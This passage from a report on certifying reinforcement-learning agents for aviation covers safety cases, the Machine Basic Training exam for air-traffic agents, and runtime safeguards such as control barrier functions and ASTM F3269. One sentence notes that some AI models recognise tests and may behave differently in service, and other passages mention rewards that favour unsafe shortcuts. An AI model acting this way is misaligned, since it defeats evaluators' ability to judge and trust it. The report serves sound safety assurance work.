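| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft; target of 31 December 2026 | No; left to Issue 2 |
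| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Principles only, with no requirements specific to RL |

### Scaling the evidence by criticality and autonomy

Developers could scale the evidence for an RL agent by criticality, meaning the worst effect of a mistake, and by autonomy, meaning how much the agent does without a person. A single set of requirements would be too strict for some agents and too lax for others. EASA's framework already varies the depth of most of its requirements in this way, so extending this to RL would not need a new structure.

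An agent's criticality can differ widely from its autonomy. An agent that schedules aircraft cleaning could run without supervision and do little harm. An agent that advises pilots when a collision is imminent leaves the final action to them, but a wrong recommendation could kill everyone on board. If regulators looked only at autonomy, they would demand more evidence for the cleaning agent than for the collision agent.

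The evidence developers need also depends on each scale. As criticality rises, they need stronger evidence that the simulator is valid, wider searches for rare failures and more independent checks. As autonomy rises, they need to show that the agent detects when it has left its operational design domain and that something can take over. For an adviser, they need to show that the user can understand a recommendation and reject it in time. A collision adviser that gives the pilot five seconds to react has low formal autonomy, but nobody can review its reasoning in that time, so it would be safer to rate its autonomy by what the pilot can realistically do.

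The scheme depends on classifying the agent correctly, and RL makes this difficult. Engineers normally assess criticality by asking what happens if a function is lost or gives a wrong output. An RL agent can also take a series of individually reasonable actions that together lead to a dangerous situation, such as a run of clearances that leaves an aircraft with no safe way out. Assessing only single outputs would underestimate the agent's criticality.

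### A safety case for a learned component

In a safety case, developers instead start with their claims about the finished system, then set out the argument and evidence for them. The University of York's AMLAS method structures safety cases for supervised learning, with stages for scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as an iterative process called AMLAS-RL, and illustrates it with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

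Suppose the vehicle works in a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second, and its owner will tolerate at most one collision in 1,000 trips. The developers first translate this into a requirement on the policy. If the vehicle responds after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 0.4 metres before braking and another metre while it stops. At full speed the policy must therefore start braking at least 1.4 metres from an obstacle, plus a margin for sensor error. The safety case might then contain these claims:

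| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A 1.4-metre distance plus margin prevents collisions | Hazard analysis and braking tests | Someone may step out closer than that |
| The simulator is credible for this task | Measured braking, delays and sensor errors | Training may have exploited an error that nobody measured |
| The reward does not favour unsafe behaviour | Analysis of its trade-offs, and inspection of the trained policy | The policy may accept a rare collision to save time |
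| The chosen policy meets the requirement in simulation | 3,000 new trips without a collision | The test scenarios may omit a common layout |
| The real vehicle behaves like the simulated one | Matched trips on the finished hardware | There may be too few to reveal a rare difference |

The 3,000 trips come from the zero-failure bound of 3/n. Developers may also have to return to an earlier stage if a claim is weak. If the matched trips show that the real brakes respond after 0.4 seconds, the vehicle needs 1.8 metres instead of 1.4, and the developers have to correct the simulator, retrain the policy and repeat the tests. This is the main practical reason to make the process iterative.

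Missing evidence about the reward is easier to notice in a safety case than in a list of objectives. A safety case also lets developers use methods that no standard mentions yet, which is valuable for RL. But the people who write it usually want approval, and may look only for evidence that the system is safe. The British air force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the hazard.

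### Does a good process show that the product is safe?

DO-178C and ED-324 rely heavily on how developers work, and engineers have long disagreed about how much this proves. The best argument for relying on process is that no feasible test programme can demonstrate a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so approval at that level has to use other evidence. Airliners have also flown for decades with software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, and coding errors have very rarely caused fatal accidents.

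A further argument, probably a stronger one, applies to trained models. A test result means little unless the assessor knows how the developers obtained it. They could have adjusted the policy until it passed, or tried dozens of versions and submitted the luckiest. Inspecting the finished policy would not show this, so only records of the process can show that the test was fair.

ED-324 does not claim that process is enough by itself. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the draft as "performance-based", with requirements set at the system level. The draft limits the risk from its own novelty by excluding models that learn in service and all uses above level C.

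Critics answer that no one has measured how completing a set of objectives affects the failure rate. Experienced engineers, cautious designs and alert pilots may contribute as much to the good record of airliner software as the objectives do. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council committee argued that developers should state explicit claims about the product and support them with direct evidence.

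A sound software process can also implement a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software worked as specified, but the specification let it act on a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

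RL adds to the critics' case, because one documented process can produce many different policies. Jiang and Yang's 12 rocket-landing controllers came from different stages of training, and only one passed their test. Training records would look almost the same for neighbouring versions, so an assessor could not have used them to decide which one to trust. DO-178C's good record does not extend to learned policies either, because they have no comparable history.

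The critics are right that process evidence cannot replace tests of the particular policy that will go into service. How much those tests can establish depends on the level. If an assessor applied the target for a major failure, one in 100,000 flight hours, to a level C policy, the zero-failure bound would require 300,000 hours without such a failure. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year with the policy under supervision, would accumulate those hours in one year. At level A the same fleet would need 10,000 years, so the approval would have to rest mainly on process evidence and on whatever stops the policy's mistakes from taking effect.

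## Examining an agent as a human candidate is examined

Training records cannot show whether a particular policy is good enough, so someone has to examine the trained policy itself. Aviation already examines people this way. No authority can inspect a pilot's brain or list every experience that shaped a controller's judgement, so examiners watch the candidate work, often in a simulator, and decide from what they see. According to the argument from parity, an agent that passes the tests that qualify a person should receive the same authority.

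### How far simulators qualify people

The best support for parity comes from airline pilot training. A pilot who flies one type of airliner needs a new qualification, called a type rating, to fly another. The pilot can earn it entirely in a simulator and then fly the new type for the first time with passengers on board, beside a training captain.

In the United States, an applicant can take the whole practical test for a jet in a simulator rated Level C or higher, where D is the most realistic level, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Pilots without relevant experience, such as a rating on another jet of the same class, receive a restricted rating and normally have to fly 25 hours supervised by a qualified captain before they can command the aircraft themselves.

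A former European rule, *Appendix 1 to JAR-FCL 1.261(c)(2)*, based the flying experience a pilot needed on the quality of the simulator. Training in a Level C simulator required 1,500 hours or 250 flights on a relevant type, while Level D required only 500 hours or 100 flights. A better simulator could therefore replace some real flying but not all of it. The pilot could use the new rating only with one airline until the supervised flights were complete. The EU's aircrew regulation, in the version on EUR-Lex (2026), also includes requirements for certifying the simulators.

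Controllers start in simulators as well. The first stage of their training at NATS is the Area Basic course, five months of classroom teaching and about 30 simulator exercises. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* notes that trainees must pass it to progress to advanced training. The full training takes three years and includes handling live traffic beside an instructor, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) explains that even qualified controllers may work only on sectors for which they have been trained and "validated". UK controllers must also control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep that validation.

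Passing the same test as a human candidate entitles an agent to less than it first seems to. A pilot's simulator test adds to a record of real flying, which an agent fresh from training does not have. A trainee air traffic controller who passes the Area Basic course earns a place on the next course, so an agent that passed the same exam could claim permission to attempt something harder under supervision.

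### Machine Basic Training

The Project Bluebird partners have turned the Area Basic course into Machine Basic Training, an examination for agents. Carvell and colleagues published the method and its first results in January 2026.

The exam content comes from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's training requirements, which include 39 objectives that NATS assesses through practical exercises. Over a year of workshops, controllers and instructors decided which of these objectives an agent should have to meet. They kept the core of the job and left out tasks that would complicate the engineering without testing the agent's control of traffic.

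| Competency | What a human trainee has to do | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft apart, using methods that would still work if no further instruction came | The same |
| Controlling | Turn, climb and descend aircraft effectively within the sector | Mostly the same, but testers can switch the wind off |
| Planning | Foresee conflicts and prepare for them | The same |
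| Coordination | Agree with neighbouring sectors where and at what level aircraft will cross, then keep to it | Meet agreements fixed in advance |
| Communication | Speak correctly to pilots and manage the radio frequency | Almost nothing; commands go through software |
| Human factors | Recover from mistakes and respond well to training | Nothing |

Agents can practise on about 30 exercises as often as their developers like. The examination uses three other exercises, which the college hides from agents and trainees alike. An instructor watches each thirty-minute run, grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report with reasons. A certified assessor then reads all three reports and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The candidate needs a satisfactory mark in every competency. The examination has no numerical pass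 mark. One small slip rarely fails a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.

Because the grading relies so heavily on judgement, the team tested whether instructors agreed with one another. It mixed recordings of human trainees and agents, 19 runs in all, and had at least seven instructors grade each run independently. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both figures were far higher than those from randomly shuffled scores, and instructors were as consistent about agents as about people.

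Carvell and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. The correlation of 0.59 is high enough to show that the grades are meaningful, but rather low when only one instructor grades each run. If the scores followed a normal distribution, two instructors would disagree about which of two runs was better nearly 30 per cent of the time. Examiners could easily fix this by replaying each run to more instructors. Averaging three sets of grades would raise the reliability from about 0.6 to about 0.8.

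The exam also runs on different software from the college's. BluebirdDT, the project's digital twin, predicts aircraft movements differently from the college simulator, and a small difference could remove a conflict that the exercise was designed to contain. The team therefore fed BluebirdDT the instructions that human trainees had given in the college simulator between November 2024 and June 2025, and compared the flight paths from the two systems. Instructors suggested that an average error of up to 2.5 nautical miles laterally or 500 feet vertically, half the separation minimum, would be unlikely to change the conflicts.

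| Exercise | Trainee runs replayed | Aircraft within the limits | Mean lateral error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand. The comparison between the two simulators is convincing evidence that agents faced nearly the same exercises as trainees, but it does not show that either simulator matches real aircraft. It also covers only the kinds of instruction that trainees gave, and an agent might steer aircraft in ways no trainee tried.

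Two agents, neither trained by reinforcement learning, took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers. Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and levels, then uses an evolutionary search to find safe, efficient routes. Hawk took the exam again in August 2025, after its developers had revised its rules.

| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
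|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The written reports explain much of Hawk's improvement. In the first round, three aircraft failed to reach the levels agreed with neighbouring sectors, one by so much that two other sectors became involved. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans did not always consider the overall situation. The developers changed the rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft sooner, and in the second round every aircraft left at the agreed level.

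This feedback is useful, but it slightly weakens the second result. Hawk apparently took the same three exercises both times, and its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes before the second attempt. To avoid this problem, a college would need to set new exercises for each attempt.

Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, attributes one agent's failure to a lack of computing power. In CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI*, Cannon says that the agent's underlying design was sound, but that the team had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. This may be right, and it gives the developers something to work on. The fail was still fair, because the agent would have to keep up with real traffic too, and a faster version would have to pass the exam itself.

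### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

Both agents kept every pair of aircraft far enough apart and still failed on safety, because they did not *ensure* separation. Some of their instructions would have worked only if nothing went wrong.

Suppose aircraft A is cruising at 32,000 feet, and aircraft B is at 30,000 feet on a path that will cross A's in four minutes. B wants to climb to 34,000 feet. If the controller clears B to that altitude and it climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, it will get there two minutes before the paths cross and pass 2,000 feet above A, twice the minimum separation. But the pilot may be slow to start the climb, or the aircraft may be heavy and climb slowly. At 500 feet per minute, B would be at A's altitude when the paths crossed.

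A trained controller would clear B only to 31,000 feet, then clear it higher after it had passed beneath A. That instruction keeps the aircraft 1,000 feet apart even if B climbs slowly or a radio fails. In a simulator where B climbs briskly, neither method causes a loss of separation, so the difference between them doesn't show up in a log of distances, though an instructor can see it.

The assessor noted six failures to ensure separation in Hawk's runs and one unsafe clearance that Hawk corrected only afterwards, by assigning headings. Falcon failed to ensure separation in several situations. The distinction between ensuring separation and merely avoiding its loss would matter even more for a learning agent, because training that rewarded only avoiding losses of separation would favour the direct climb, which is quicker and usually works.

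Developers can translate part of the instructors' standard into numbers. In their separate experiment with the project's RL agent, Carvell and colleagues penalised dangerous courses before the aircraft came close. If two aircraft are d nautical miles apart and the simulator predicts that they will pass within m miles of each other, the penalty is:

(d/150 − 1) · exp(−(m/5)²)

For aircraft 30 miles apart, this is −0.68 if they are due to pass within two miles of each other and −0.015 if they are due to pass ten miles apart. This matches what a controller means by safety much better than a penalty for actual losses of separation does. But it relies on a single prediction, so it does not account for a pilot who responds late or an unexpected wind.

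*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer rule-based agent that tests each instruction in simulation before issuing it. Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic in normal conditions, with different winds, and with late responses from pilots. It also simulates fifteen minutes of lost radio contact, in which every aircraft continues to follow its last instruction. It accepts only plans that keep aircraft apart in all these cases. Tests so far have used simplified scenarios, and Mallard has not yet taken the Machine Basic Training exam. It would also be checking its plans in BluebirdDT, the simulator that runs the exam, so if heavy aircraft climb faster in BluebirdDT than in reality, neither Mallard's checks nor the exam will reveal the error.

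### No learned agent has yet passed

The only RL agent to have passed this exam is a hypothetical one in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. The project's real agent is not ready for it. In its hardest published test, it guided two aircraft at the same altitude across an invented sector. It lost separation in one of 100 episodes, while a version trained with a larger choice of turns lost it in nine. It also issued an average of 81 instructions per half-hour episode, or one every 22 seconds, compared with seven when it did not have to avoid collisions. An instructor would probably mark it down for controlling as well as for safety. The exam exercises also include climbs, descents and agreements with other sectors, which were not part of this test.

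Other work on learned agents uses much weaker tests. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) shows its agent reaching a target while avoiding a no-fly zone in a sample episode, and analyses which inputs influenced its choices. This can help developers understand the agent, but it is far from an examination in which an outside examiner sets the exercises.

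A learned agent would also be harder to correct after a fail. Hawk's developers could edit the rules for exit levels without changing the others. An RL agent's developers would have to change the reward or the training scenarios and retrain it, and the new policy might lose marks in a competency where the old one had done well.

### What the exam takes for granted

Three half-hour exercises cover only a tiny part of a controller's job. The college can draw a broader conclusion about a human trainee because it knows a great deal about people. For example, a trainee who resolves a crossing conflict at 30,000 feet will recognise the same conflict at 28,000. Instructors have also watched the trainee for five months, and written and oral exams have tested knowledge of subjects such as aviation law.

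This background knowledge affects what an examiner can conclude from a pass. Suppose that competent candidates pass an exam 90 per cent of the time and incompetent ones 20 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the trainees who take it are competent, then about 95 per cent of those who pass are competent. If only 20 per cent of agents are competent, then an agent that passes has about a 53 per cent chance of being competent. The true figure may be lower, because the college designed its exercises to catch the mistakes that people make, and an agent with a different kind of fault might pass far more than 20 per cent of the time.

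Language models have shown such a fault. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the radio conversation from a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. Each model took the controller's part and answered the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time. The models reliably sounded like controllers but often left out the operational content. When the controller had to end radar service and pass the aircraft to Hayward on a new frequency, one model, which had drifted into acknowledging everything, replied "Roger". After the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the correct handover and frequency.

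A trainee who has mastered controllers' phraseology has almost always learned what the phrases are for, so fluent radio work is a fair sign of competence in a trainee, but it was a poor sign in these models. Newer models may well do better, since several of these were small and even the strongest, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the latest. An examiner would still be wrong to give newer models as much credit for fluency as a human trainee gets.

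Some advanced AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in an exam than in service.

Strict parity can err in the other direction by penalising an agent for being unlike a person. Falcon lost marks in controlling partly because it looked for optimised routes instead of the orderly, repeatable patterns that the college teaches. Some of those patterns might not matter if Falcon ran a sector alone, but they matter a great deal if a human controller may have to take over, because the controller would inherit traffic arranged in an unfamiliar way.

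### Better exams for machines

Supporters of parity can reply that an agent can take many more exams than a person, since it can run overnight a thousand exercises that would take a trainee months. But the value of this exam lies in the instructors, and one instructor would need 500 hours to grade a thousand half-hour runs. Automatic scoring would remove that limit but bring back the problem the instructors were there to solve. A compromise would be to score every run automatically and have instructors review the worst and strangest ones, and a random sample to check for anything the scores miss.

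An agent's repeatability is a more distinctive advantage. A trainee who passed on Tuesday might have failed on Wednesday, but a frozen, deterministic policy does not vary from day to day. An examiner who doubts an instruction can therefore rewind the run, slow one aircraft's climb, and see whether the aircraft still stay apart. An examiner can't do this with a person, who would remember the first attempt. BluebirdDT already lets controllers replay a run, take over individual aircraft, and inspect the agent's plans where it has any.

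Repeatability does not extend to situations the exam left out, and live traffic never repeats itself exactly. Repeatability also means that every copy of an agent has the same blind spots, whereas human controllers working different sectors probably don't.

The most valuable change would be to add exercises designed for machines, many of which would look pointless to a human candidate. The RL agent, for example, receives its aircraft data as an ordered list. If a tester swaps two aircraft in the list, the traffic is the same and the agent should give each aircraft the same instruction as before, but an ordinary neural network is not guaranteed to do so. A tester could also mirror the sector, freeze one aircraft's radar position for thirty seconds, supply an outdated flight plan, or have a pilot ignore an instruction. The exam should also include very easy exercises, because an agent trained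 mostly on heavy traffic may behave oddly with a single aircraft.

These exercises would expose more faults, and instructors could still grade the results by the usual standard. But testers can only write exercises for weaknesses they have thought of. Automated searches for failures can find others, and an exam that used both methods would be much harder to pass by luck. It would no longer be the exam that people take, however, so the argument for granting authority would depend on the agent's own test results, graded by the human standard.

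### What a pass would mean to colleagues

Colleagues also use exams to judge how far to rely on someone. Procter and Rouncefield observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and interviewed them about trust. Controllers treat a colleague's training and validation as a baseline for trust, which then grows as they work together. They work cautiously with a newly validated colleague and spell out their intentions. With someone they know well, they leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that save time and fuel.

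Controllers are more cautious with their current tools. They learn where a tool tends to be wrong and check its output against other sources, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision. An agent that recommended instructions would be somewhere between a tool and a colleague, and it is unclear which habits controllers would apply to it.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon. The display marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its next decision, which let the controllers diagnose some errors. For instance, Hawk had treated a faster aircraft as a threat to a slower one ahead, although it was catching up at only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". At another point, the controllers could not understand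 why Hawk kept steering an aircraft when it could have let the aircraft resume its own navigation.

Falcon showed its complete plan for every aircraft, which the controllers found informative but "a lot to interpret". They often thought neither agent controlled well, and their trust dropped further each time an agent repeated a mistake. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be safe and transparent and still not earn trust if it doesn't work to controllers' standards. These preliminary findings come from a small number of sessions, but they suggest that passing an examination would earn an agent controllers' goodwill for only a short time.

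An instructor can ask a trainee "why did you do that?" and learn whether a good instruction came from good reasoning. Hawk's instructions can be traced to a rule and Falcon's to a plan. An RL policy has neither, so an examiner might have to change the traffic slightly and see when the instruction changes. This would show what the policy responds to, which is less informative than a reason but harder to fake than a fluent explanation.

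### Licensing machines as professionals

In May 2012, Nevada gave one of Google's self-driving cars a human-style road test before licensing it for trials on public roads. The car passed, but Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2014 that Google had chosen the route and set limits on the road and weather conditions, and that its engineers had to take control twice. A learner driver who chose the route and needed someone else to take the wheel would have failed, so the car was not held to the same standard as a human. Machine Basic Training is a much fairer test because it uses hidden exercises and an independent assessor.

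In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and colleagues asked whether regulators should license clinical AI somewhat as they license clinicians. Device regulation approves a product for a stated purpose, which suits an insulin pump better than a system that can take on many clinical tasks and changes often. A licence could instead combine entry tests with supervised practice, a defined scope of work and continuing review. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it.

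Some critics object to the tests themselves. In *It's Time to Bench the Medical Exam Benchmark* (2025), Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer argued that success on medical licensing questions is weak evidence of how a language model will perform in a clinic, and called for evaluation on real clinical tasks. Written questions supply the relevant facts, but much of a doctor's skill lies in finding them. Supporters of licensing can accept this criticism because they also want supervised practice, but the exam then becomes a minor part of their case.

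Accountability is a harder problem, because a licence works partly by giving its holder something to lose. The risk of losing a career discourages doctors from cutting corners. Software has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on a company. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but a company is responsible for how they drive.

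Withdrawing a licence would also work differently. When a medical board suspends one doctor, the rest of the hospital keeps running, but if it suspended a system that a thousand hospitals used, all of them would lose it on the same day. The board would therefore be under pressure to look for reasons not to act. Regulators could reduce that pressure by requiring each hospital to show in advance that it can work without the system.

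The narrow scope of a controller's authority would be easier to copy than the whole professional licence. A controller validated on one sector can't automatically work another, and the validation lapses without regular practice. An agent doesn't forget, but the airspace it works in changes. Its pass could therefore apply to one sector and one version of its software, and expire when NATS redraws the routes or the developers retrain the policy.

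## Limiting what the agent can do in operation

No examination can cover every situation an agent will meet in service. Engineers can instead accept that a learned policy will sometimes choose a dangerous action, build a simple safeguard to stop that action from taking effect, and certify the safeguard rather than the agent. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this method, called runtime assurance, to a 1998 proposal for industrial control systems (*ASTM F3269*, 2021).

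The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. US Air Force F-16s have carried it since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

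### Certifying the safeguard instead of the agent

In runtime assurance, the agent proposes an action at each step, and a monitor predicts whether the vehicle could still stay safe afterwards. If it could, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, a filter alters the action or a backup controller replaces it. The monitor requires the vehicle's state and the proposed action, but not how the agent chose it, so developers can retrain the agent without verifying the safeguard again.

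Suppose an agent proposes a catastrophic action once in 1,000 hours, and the safeguard misses one such action in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an accident will happen about once in 10 million hours. By the zero-failure bound, testers could support the safeguard's miss rate with 30,000 interventions without a miss. Supporting the same accident rate by testing the agent alone would take 30 million accident-free hours.

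The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the agent and the monitor fail independently. A faulty sensor can cause the agent's mistake and also hide it from the monitor. The agent's quality still matters, because a retrained version that made mistakes ten times as often would cause ten times as many accidents with the same safeguard.

### Stopping before a wall

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not the safe set, because it has not crashed yet but will. A monitor that checked only for collisions would react too late.

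For a vehicle d metres from a wall, moving towards it at v metres per second and able to brake at b metres per second squared, the stopping distance is v²/2b. The safety margin is therefore:

h = d − v²/2b

The vehicle is in the safe set whenever h is zero or more. To keep it there, the safeguard must make sure that h does not fall any further once it reaches zero. A control barrier function applies a stricter rule that also works before the vehicle reaches the edge:

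dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. With α = 1 per second, a margin of 9 metres may shrink by at most 9 metres per second. If the vehicle accelerates at a, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b), and the rule becomes a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 8 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and its agent keeps commanding an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The table shows what a filter with α = 1 would do at four distances at that speed.

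| Distance to wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 24 m | +4 | +1, as requested |
| 25 m | 9 m | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 20 m | 4 m | −1 | −1 (moderate braking) |
| 16 m | 0 m | −2 | −2 (full braking) |

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey, the guarantee holds only if the system starts in the safe set and some permitted command always satisfies the rule. The model must also be right. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 1.5 metres per second squared, a vehicle that starts braking 16 metres from the wall will hit it at 4 metres per second.

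### Switching, filtering and full backup

The filter in the table changes the agent's command as little as it can, whereas a switching safeguard either leaves the command unchanged or replaces it completely. Suppose a switching safeguard checks the same vehicle every half second by simulating the agent's next move followed by full braking. When the vehicle is 25 metres from the wall, the agent's acceleration would leave it 20.9 metres away and needing 18.1 metres to stop, so the safeguard allows the command. At 20 metres, the acceleration would leave it 15.9 metres away and still needing 18.1 metres, so the safeguard brakes fully at once and stops the vehicle 4 metres from the wall.

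Switching gives the agent more freedom in this example, but it intervenes abruptly. It can also cause chattering, where control flips rapidly between the agent and the backup. Designers can prevent this by latching the backup, so it stays in control until a further condition is met. Filtering is smoother, but it usually needs a formula for the safe set, which can be very hard to find for a complex vehicle. A switching safeguard can instead use a simulation of its backup manoeuvre.

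In the CubeSat paper, Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish safeguards by what happens to the mission. A recovery guardrail only averts a particular danger, for example by pointing a satellite's solar panels at the Sun and contacting the ground. A reversionary guardrail hands control to a trusted controller that can finish the job, as the Astrobee robot's standard controller could have done after the failed docking. Reversionary guardrails are more useful but harder to provide, because developers often turn to a learned agent when no conventional controller does the job well.

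The choice also depends on which commands the safeguard can change. A guardrail on a policy that only chooses directions, like the CubeSat's, cannot directly limit torque and tends to intervene sooner than necessary. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) applies its filter to torque instead. At each step, the filter finds the torque closest to the agent's choice that keeps the spacecraft from pointing into a forbidden zone. Because the spacecraft keeps turning between steps, the filter enforces a safe set slightly smaller than the real one.

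### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into a standard for aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It calls the part that nobody has assured by normal methods the "complex function". That part can be a neural network, a bought-in component without development records, or even a human pilot. Four assured parts surround it:

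| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for errors and for consistency with other measurements |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects which function should be in control |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source |
| Recovery function | Produces commands that keep the aircraft within its limits |

The monitor triggers the recovery at a threshold inside the real safety limit, which leaves time to complete it. Designers have to add up every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre. If the aircraft crosses the safety limit, the safeguard has failed, even if no accident follows.

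Designers must also work out the safeguard's coverage, meaning the conditions in which some monitor can detect the problem and some recovery function can deal with it. If a drone's monitor works at any height but its parachute needs 50 metres to open, the safeguard does not cover flight below 50 metres, including every landing. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, say that designers must fill such a gap with another monitor or recovery function, or forbid the agent from operating there.

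Certification under the standard is still not easy, because the safeguard must meet the assurance level that the agent's job would have required. If a failure in that job could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function all need level A development. This is feasible for a few simple rules and a well-understood manoeuvre. It would be much harder for a monitor that had to recognise people in camera images, since that monitor would probably need its own neural network. ASTM also warns designers not to use the method to make up for a badly designed complex function.

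One example in the standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot as a second backup. Another example is a cargo drone that ends its flight if it crosses a virtual fence, so it cannot reach a populated area. Its recovery function sacrifices the drone to protect the people below, which would be unacceptable with passengers aboard.

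### Proofs that depend on a model

A safeguard's rules can contain mistakes, so some researchers use computers to prove the rules correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer built a verified sandbox for an agent that is still learning. They start from a proof that a set of actions is safe in a mathematical model of the vehicle. A controller monitor then restricts the agent to those actions, and the agent learns which of them works best.

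A separate model monitor checks whether the vehicle is behaving as the proof assumes. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The model predicts that the car will travel 5.25 metres and reach 11 metres per second. If the car does something else, perhaps because the road is icy, the proof no longer applies.

The sandbox then lets the agent try any action, including unverified ones. Fulton and Platzer reason that the approved actions may be unsafe when the model is wrong. They reward the agent for returning to conditions that the model describes, and report preliminary simulations in which this reduced the number of unsafe states. Safety is not guaranteed during that period, however, so this kind of experimentation is poorly suited to an aircraft carrying passengers. A frozen policy could not learn to return to those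 conditions, so its designers would need a backup that works in a wider range of conditions than the model covers.

### Monitors that forecast failure

The safeguards described so far use equations of motion. Another type of monitor, often called a watchdog, learns from experience which situations tend to end badly. For its watchdog, BetterNet, the CubeSat team recorded the activity inside the policy's network during simulated missions, then fitted a statistical model to predict from it whether the satellite would meet both its pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements. BetterNet also produces an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike those in the simulations.

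When the team applied BetterNet to the flight data, its forecast began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That warning would be long enough for a backup to take over, or for an operator in radio contact to respond. But one event in one flight is not enough to estimate how often the watchdog misses a failure or raises a false alarm. The outlier score also stayed low, meaning that conditions resembled the simulations, so the flight was a fairly easy test.

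The forecast combined pointing accuracy with the much more important requirement of avoiding the Sun, and the satellite missed its target only because it was avoiding the Sun. If a low forecast had automatically triggered a backup designed only for pointing, the backup could have turned the satellite too close to the Sun. The paper leaves testing of its guardrails to future work, so the flight is evidence only for the watchdog.

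SMARLA, a monitor that Zolfagharian developed alongside the STARLA testing method, learns which patterns in the agent's Q-values (its estimates of the future reward from each available action) have preceded safety violations in past episodes. This is better than treating a high expected reward as a sign of safety, but it still depends on future violations resembling past ones. SMARLA's designers also have to choose an alarm threshold, and a lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

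### Flying a fighter with safeguards

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. In December 2022, agents trained in simulation flew it for the first time, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. By September 2023 it had made 21 test flights and fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots aboard could disconnect the agent with a switch, and DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

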